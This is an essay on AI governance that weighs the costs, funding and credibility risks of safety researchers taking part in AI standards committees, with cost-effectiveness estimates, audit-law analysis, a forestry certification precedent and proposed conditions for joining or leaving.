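For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Räuker and Aird invited 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about long-term AI governance, and received 107 responses, in October and November 2022. Respondents said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing AI risk in general but broader than a single project. Räuker and Aird also asked for their overall plan for managing advanced AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and when they expected transformative AI.

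The public announcement contains no ratings, so it does not show where standards work ranked or how much respondents disagreed about it. Räuker and Aird put a summary of the results in an online folder that anyone with the link can open, with a policy on how readers may share the contents. A funder who wants the ratings could start there.

The ratings would need some adjustment. One of the survey's authors later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had greatly changed which governance work was worth doing. When people answered in 2022, the AI Act was still a draft, and neither the GPAI Code nor any of the three state laws existed. Some respondents may have favoured standards because there was little else to influence.

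A second survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), has public ratings but covered a different question. Researchers at GovAI approached 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and the 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. Ninety-eight percent at least somewhat agreed that developers should do dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming and third-party model audits.

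This survey partly provides what Cihon called for in 2022, because it shows that experts supported several practices that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to standardise. But Cihon also wanted to know which practices were mature enough to standardise and which should come first. Respondents agreed, on average, with all 50 statements, so their answers help little in setting priorities. The survey also had no question about whether writing a standard was a good way to get companies to adopt any of the practices.

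### What funders have paid

Open Philanthropy has recommended at least seven grants for AI standards and risk management frameworks. Six went to two organisations in Berkeley, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

| Recipient | July 2021 | April 2022 | February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERI | $300,000 | $210,000 | $713,000 |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $25,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

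The 2024 figures come from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) and *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024). The Berkeley grants total $1,468,000. They probably paid for much of the work on the Berkeley profiles, though the grant descriptions don't mention specific documents. If they covered only the group's 2022 guidance and its three later profiles, each document cost an average of about $367,000.

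The seventh grant, for $200,000, brings the total to about $1.67 million (Open Philanthropy, *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*). That is about one and a half times the $1,095,017 over two years that the same funder recommended for a single professor's research on interpreting language models. Standards work has therefore not taken much money from technical research.

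Public money in Europe reaches more people in smaller amounts. The European Commission says that StandICT.eu has given over 7 million euros to more than 900 experts, or roughly 7,800 euros each. That is about half the amount per person in the sample budget for a German nonprofit. The Commission also gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, which can use them to hire experts when a committee lacks technical knowledge or a range of views.

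### An estimate with assumed numbers

The value of standards work depends on several things going right in succession. A simple formula combines them:

Developer-years gained per person-year = (a × b × c × d) / t

A "developer-year" is one year in which one frontier developer lets competent outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities, when it otherwise would not have. The safety researcher is trying to get a clause requiring such tests into an international standard. All the inputs below are assumptions.

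| Input | Cautious set | Favourable set | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: increase in the chance that the clause is adopted | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| b: chance that the standard then binds frontier developers | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| c: chance that they then change their conduct because of it | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| d: developer-years gained if they do | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| t: person-years of work | 3 | 3 | 1 |
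| Result per person-year | 0.00067 | 0.27 | 400 |

Ten developer-years could mean five developers for two years, and twenty could mean five developers for four. Gaining one developer-year takes 1,500 person-years of work under the cautious assumptions and fewer than four under the favourable ones. At $200,000 per person-year, a developer-year would cost $300 million in the first case and $750,000 in the second.

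The chance that the standard binds anyone accounts for a factor of 20, as much as the other three differences combined. It has the widest range because a voluntary standard that no law mentions is unlikely to bind a frontier developer, while one that a regulator or required auditor relies on might well. The chance of adoption also matters, but even a very persuasive expert is only one member of a committee.

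Calculating the opportunity cost also requires an estimate of what the same person's best alternative would achieve. Suppose a policy specialist could spend one year on a state bill and raise the chance that it requires outside testing by 2 percentage points. The law would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving and binding frontier developers, and if it did, there would be a 40 percent chance that they change their conduct, for a gain of 10 developer-years. These numbers are also assumed.

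0.02 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.072 developer-years per person-year

The next table shows how likely the standard would have to be to bind frontier developers before standards work was the better choice.

| Values for a, c and d | Chance of binding needed to match the state bill |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious: 5%, 20%, 10 | Over 100%, so impossible |
| Middling: 10%, 30%, 15 | 48% |
| Favourable: 20%, 50%, 20 | 11% |

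A good chance of legal force is therefore necessary for standards work to be the better use of a specialist's time, but it is not always enough. On the cautious values, working on the state bill would be better even if the standard were certain to bind and the specialist had only half as much influence on the bill.

The formula probably gives too high a result for the favourable set, because the inputs are not independent. Companies have more reason to resist a clause that will bind them, so a high value for b tends to lower a. The formula also leaves out some benefits, such as blocking a bad clause or learning how committees work, and any harm from lending a safety researcher's name to a weak standard.

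Counting developer-years of outside testing suits laws and standards better than technical research. A better test for deception would improve the testing in every developer-year without adding more developer-years, so the formula cannot be used to compare the value of an alignment researcher's work with that of a policy specialist's.

### How audit laws could raise the value of standards

New audit laws could make some standards more likely to have force. In Illinois, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Accountants have such standards for financial and compliance work, but no settled method exists for auditing a developer's safety framework. TechNet, a trade group, objected to the bill partly because auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national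 standards.

An auditor who has to defend her conclusions will want a recognised method, and the first credible one could become the default. The Illinois act also makes large developers explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports. Critics and auditors can then examine those explanations, though the requirement does not make any particular standard mandatory.

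Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029 and submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors can also apply for a higher status as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to be audited, but if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider the fact that the developer had an audit under the law.

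An earlier version of one of the California bills would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead requires a state agency to convene working groups to help identify AI safety standards. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects the state's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

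California's agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations, and the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028. A new ISO standard probably would not be ready by then. A safety group could more realistically produce a shorter document, such as text for a Californian working group or a published audit method that evaluators and accounting firms have tried together.

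An audit standard would still have a limited effect. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the act, including the framework it wrote for itself. Better audit methods make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it ran tests, but they do not stop it from setting a lenient limit. The laws could raise b in the estimate considerably for a standard on how to audit, but much less for a general standard on AI risk management, which an Illinois developer may mention in its framework without adopting the stricter parts.

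### What different people give up

Engineers with a background in aviation, medical devices or industrial safety probably give up the least by working on standards. They know how to turn a hazard into a checkable requirement, and may have no equally good way to reduce AI risk. James Gealy, who moved from the space industry to SaferAI, is an example. The new audit laws could raise the opportunity cost for these engineers, because an audit organisation would want many of the same skills.

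A policy specialist has better alternatives to standards work. The people who helped write the GPAI Code or the amendments in Illinois influenced rules for frontier developers directly, and openings for such work don't last long. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked organisations connected with effective altruism what they lacked, and government and policy expertise was among the skills that stood out. This is weak evidence about AI governance, because the survey's totals imply only eleven answers about funding and the organisers chose participants mainly for discussions of branding and funding. Even so, a policy specialist should probably join a standards committee only when a regulator has asked for the standard or an auditor will need it.

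Alignment researchers usually give up the most by doing standards work. The committees' current work is mostly procedures, records and definitions, which others can write just as well. A year away from research could also delay the tests that a future standard would need. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in a footnote that setting standards takes a lot of time and money and is not always worth it, even for practices that experts already agree on.

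Some alignment researchers, such as those who are between projects or already know that they prefer policy, give up less by working on standards. If a researcher is the only person available who can see that a proposed test for dangerous capabilities would not work, she can explain the problem without joining the committee, which may take an afternoon.

### Dedicated staff who borrow researchers' time

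Large companies employ people, or whole teams, to follow standards bodies and bring in experts when a question needs them. In his 2022 reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon suggested that leading AI developers do the same. The standards specialist might invite a researcher to a single meeting, or circulate a planned submission within the company for comments. He added that individuals could play this role for the wider safety community, and gave Tony Barrett's work with NIST as an example.

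Suppose a nonprofit wants advice from six alignment researchers. If each of them sat on a committee for five hours a week over 46 weeks, together they would spend 1,380 hours a year. If one full-time specialist attended the meetings instead and asked each researcher for eight hours of help a year, the researchers would spend 48 hours in total. The specialist's salary is an extra cost, but she could be an engineer or lawyer who would otherwise do less valuable work in AI safety than the researchers. Only she would have to learn the committee's procedures.

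The model is easiest to use with NIST, because a specialist can send a passage from a public draft to anyone. At SC 42, she could ask the convenor to invite a researcher as a guest. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make this harder. A specialist there can ask a researcher a general question, such as how many test runs are enough to detect a rare failure, but cannot share the clause that prompted it until the enquiry. She therefore needs enough technical knowledge to know which questions to ask.

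A funder could pay for one such specialist to serve several nonprofits, with a small budget to pay researchers for their hours. The grant should also let her leave a committee when a law or code with more influence on frontier developers opens for comment. If it pays only for attendance at one committee, she has a reason to stay even after the project is unlikely to bind anyone.

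## Whether taking part lends credibility to weak standards

A specialist who sits on a committee for years without changing its text may do worse than waste her time, if her presence makes a weak standard look respectable. Set out in full, this worry is an argument with four premises:

1. The standard will be weak.
2. The presence of safety researchers makes it look stronger than it is.
3. That appearance displaces better measures, such as a stricter law.
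4. Staying away would avoid the harm.

The harm occurs only if all four are true. Suppose a researcher gives them chances of 70, 30, 20 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 2 percent. If she also has a 10 percent chance of adding a useful clause, joining does more harm than good only if the displaced measure is worth nearly five times as much as the clause. These numbers are assumed, but a law requiring outside testing of frontier models could easily be worth that much. The argument is therefore worth testing properly, even if it is probably wrong in most cases.

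### How weak the standard will be

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the AI Act nor its standards would answer the hard legal and political questions the Act raises. The prediction has held so far on acceptable risk, since prEN 18228 leaves the provider to decide what level is acceptable.

Some critics would not want a standards committee to set the acceptable level of risk. *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, proposes that EU law bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values and fundamental rights. If setting the acceptable level of risk requires that kind of judgement, a committee is right not to set it, and legislators are at fault for not doing so themselves. A standard that omits the level misleads people only when someone presents the standard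 as proof that a product is safe.

### Who notices who sat on the committee

Officials do notice who takes part, at least when they have to defend the process. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether it was risky to let private stakeholders write standards that affect fundamental rights. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the rights organisations and experts taking part, and named ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. It did not mention any changes they had made to the drafts.

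A year later, the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a similar list. It included the environmental coalition ECOS, which the Commission said appeared to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. An organization that only observes can therefore make the process look almost as balanced as one that takes an active part.

Standards bodies also benefit from being able to name who took part. JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, calls the consensus of "all relevant stakeholders" the second, invisible product of standardisation, and equates it with legitimacy. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC sent comments on the risk management and quality management drafts, but does not say whether JTC 21 accepted any.

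The Commission named no safety group in either list. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, mentions that SaferAI attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as part of a national delegation. An official could add SaferAI to the next list.

There is much less reason to think that courts or buyers care who took part in writing a standard. The presumption of conformity applies regardless of who wrote it. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks the text against criteria on matters such as clarity and testing. Buyers may see a certificate or a CE mark, but neither names the experts who worked on the standard. Researchers do not appear to have surveyed buyers of AI systems about what they know of the committees.

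If the Commission acts on the European Ombudsman's request for greater transparency, defenders of a weak standard may find it easier to give the standard credibility by citing the safety researchers who worked on it. But the researchers' objections might also become public.

### Whether weak standards have displaced stricter rules

The closest case in AI is the failed push to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the AI Act, but no law was at stake. JTC 21 has since put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a separate European standard, without the legal role of EN 18286. Some buyers may confuse the two standards.

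Forestry provides an example closer to law. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood from forests that meet its rules. Earthsight's *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform* (2021), an open letter with 34 signatories, argues that FSC's procedures had fallen below what American, British and EU law already required of importers. The signatories asked FSC not to call for a bigger role for certification in those laws, saying that this would undermine the laws. They did not name a law that certification had already weakened.

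A third case involves AI in machinery. In 2026 the EU removed machinery and its AI safety components, such as automatic braking on a forklift, from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, ETUC explains that manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, and warns that "standards cannot replace the law". The standards don't seem to have caused the gap, though they may have made it easier to accept. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, and the official reason for the change was to avoid duplicating rules.

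Missing standards can also be an argument against strict law. Late standards helped to justify postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, and TechNet cited the lack of audit standards when it opposed the Illinois bill. Researchers who refuse to help write a standard may therefore give opponents of regulation a different excuse, the lack of a standard.

There seems to be no public case in which a government rejected a stricter rule for frontier AI because a formal standard already existed. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are hardly any formal standards for frontier AI yet.

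### Who would fill the seat

A committee keeps working when a safety researcher declines to join. WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit, joined in March 2026 through the British standards body. Its account, *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), describes the meetings as made up overwhelmingly of company representatives. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A safety researcher who stays out may therefore have no replacement, which leaves the drafting to the people already there.

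SC 42 provides some evidence that weak definitions can go unchallenged when critics are absent. An anonymous expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged its definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, until JTC 21 examined it for use with the AI Act.

Staying away would also do little to the standard's reputation. If Algorithm Audit had refused to take part, the Commission could still have named four other organisations. A joint withdrawal by consumer groups, trade unions and rights organisations would be more serious. The AI Act requires CEN and CENELEC to help relevant stakeholders participate effectively, as CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) acknowledges. They could hardly claim to have done so if all those groups had left.

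Safety researchers could not organise such a withdrawal alone, and some of the groups they would need have strong reasons to stay. ANEC, for example, exists to represent consumers in standardisation and receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year from the EU for its work across all fields.

Some critics want to take contested decisions away from the standards bodies. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the European Commission should take over standards for digital products that cause significant political disagreement and issue them as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. A nonprofit can campaign for this change whether or not it has a seat on a standards committee.

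### Critics who keep their seats

ETUC and ANEC take part in JTC 21 and publicly criticise the arrangement. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights should not go to private organisations. ETUC still convened its own task force in June 2025 to prepare comments on two of the committee's drafts.

ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and its *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts that a charitable fund pays for. Yet in their joint paper, ANEC and BEUC say that civil society's participation in European standardisation is marginal and that its views are often disregarded. They distinguish access (being allowed into the meeting) from effective participation.

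Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed what's next* makes a similar distinction, and argues that standards can gain legitimacy only if civil society is properly engaged. On that view, participants can rightly lend credibility to a standard they have really shaped, and the harm comes when a committee gains credibility from their presence without properly engaging them.

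Several civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference, though this is their own assessment. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, wanted to wait for the votes before judging whether the extra participation had any effect.

The Commission cited ETUC and ANEC as evidence of inclusiveness even though both openly criticised the system. But a journalist or member of parliament can quickly find out that neither organisation endorses it, which they could not do if the two had kept quiet.

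### Greenpeace leaves the Forest Stewardship Council

Greenpeace International helped found FSC in the early 1990s. On 26 March 2018, it announced that it would not renew its membership or join any other timber certification scheme (Greenpeace International, 2018).

In 2014 FSC's members passed a motion, which Greenpeace helped write, to end logging in large areas of undisturbed forest. Nearly four years later certified companies were still logging there, according to a Greenpeace adviser quoted in Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*. Greenpeace also wanted FSC to publish audit reports, supply-chain certificates and maps of certified logging areas. The members had voted down a motion on the maps four months before Greenpeace left.

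Greenpeace International gave up its FSC membership, though FSC's director said he would still welcome its views. He and the Greenpeace adviser both thought the exit might not change much.

The message was also less clear than Greenpeace might have wanted. FSC (2018) attributed the decision to Greenpeace's policy of decentralisation, and FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) stressed that Greenpeace USA still strongly supported FSC. Several national offices remained members. Greenpeace Canada stayed to monitor FSC's performance and continued to recommend certification to Canadian companies. Even Greenpeace International still lent FSC some credibility after giving up its membership. According to TTJ, a timber trade journal, it told companies that needed new wood fibre to prefer wholly FSC-certified material, with extra checks.

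More than three years later, Greenpeace's main demands were still unmet. The open letter of October 2021 again asked for maps and audit reports. It also reported that lobbying by logging interests had weakened and then effectively eliminated the limits on logging in undisturbed forests. Nobody can know whether Greenpeace would have done better by staying.

Leaving FSC did let Greenpeace return to what its adviser called the role of an "independent watchdog". According to Earthsight's letter, most of FSC's more meaningful steps, such as cutting ties with certain companies, came after outside investigations and press coverage. But some signatories of the letter were still FSC members, so an organisation did not have to leave to criticise FSC in public.

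A standards committee differs from a certification scheme in ways that make leaving even less effective.

| | FSC | A committee such as JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Organisations, under their own names | Mostly experts appointed by national bodies, with no public list |
| What a customer sees | A label that depends on public trust | Perhaps a CE mark, which covers the whole of the relevant law |
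| Why companies use it | Customers prefer certified wood | It is the easiest way to show compliance |
| What an exit removes | A well-known supporter of the label | One of about 200 experts |

FSC depends on its reputation, so a boycott of its wood could hurt it directly, whereas companies would still want the presumption of conformity even if every safety nonprofit left JTC 21. Since the departure of a famous founding member did little to FSC, a small nonprofit should not expect much from threatening to leave a committee.

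### Conditions to set before joining

An organisation can best avoid lending undeserved credibility to a weak standard by deciding in advance what it will accept. For example, a safety nonprofit might do this before joining a committee that is writing a process standard under which, as with prEN 18228, the provider decides which risks are acceptable.

The nonprofit should first work out what is already settled and what is still open. If the standard's scope rules out setting risk levels, the hope of getting a common limit is not a reason to join. A nonprofit that thinks a standard without a common limit does more harm than good should stay out and ask legislators or the Commission to set the limit instead.

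If it can accept that gap, it should write down the least it wants from the rest of the text. For this standard, the conditions might be:

- The provider shall state its limits, with reasons, before testing begins.
- The provider shall not release a system that exceeds them.
- Someone who did not develop the system shall review the limits.

The nonprofit should also insist on being free to describe the standard's weaknesses in public. Some seats do not allow this. The NIST consortium, for example, lets members describe their role only in a fixed statement. A funder should see the nonprofit's conditions before paying for the work. Publishing them makes them harder to abandon quietly.

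### Dissent while the work continues

The nonprofit can publish the three rules it wants without breaching confidentiality, as long as it does not quote the draft. Once the enquiry opens, it can also publish comments on particular clauses. WITNESS already does something similar. It has announced that it is proposing definitions and tests for watermarks in JTC 21's computer vision standards, and it publishes its general positions.

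Suppose the group changes "shall not release" to "should not release". The nonprofit's expert can file a sustained objection and try to persuade a national body to adopt it. But the minutes recording the objection are confidential, so it doesn't correct the public impression that everyone was satisfied. The nonprofit should publish its own version of the objection at the enquiry stage, without identifying its opponents.

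A nonprofit can also take the objection to the Commission, whose criteria for citing a standard include wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets a provider choose any limit and then exceed it arguably fails that criterion. After citation, an EU member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A nonprofit cannot start this procedure, but it can supply technical arguments for the objection.

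When the standard comes out, the nonprofit should state what it does not cover. For this standard, three sentences would be enough:

> A company that follows this standard has set its own limits on risk and checked its system against them. Nobody outside the company has to agree that those limits are safe enough. Following the standard does not show that the underlying general-purpose model is safe.

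The nonprofit should put this statement next to every mention of its committee work, including in grant reports. If an official cites its participation as evidence that the standard is good, the nonprofit can send the official the same statement and ask for a correction.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

People who have spent two years on a draft will find reasons to stay for a third. If they decide in advance what would make them leave, their choice will depend less on how they feel at the time.

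| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The enquiry draft does not require written limits with reasons | Ask national bodies to vote no, and leave if the group refuses to add the requirement |
| "Shall not release" becomes "should not release" | Object and publish the objection, but stay to defend the duty to state limits |
| An official or standards body presents the nonprofit's presence as approval and refuses to correct this | Leave and publish the reasons |
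| A government cites the standard as a reason to drop a stricter law | Oppose the government publicly, and leave if membership prevents this |
| The group has accepted nothing of substance after 18 months | Leave, unless the expert has blocked a specific harmful clause |

If a nonprofit leaves, it can achieve the most by doing so during the enquiry, when it can publicly point to the clauses that made it leave and national bodies can still vote against the draft.

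The nonprofit should publish its reasons on the day it leaves, before anyone else explains the decision for it, and agree on a common message with any partner that is staying. It also has to decide whether to keep recommending the standard to companies. If it does, it should explain why the standard is worth following even though staying on the committee was no longer worth its time.
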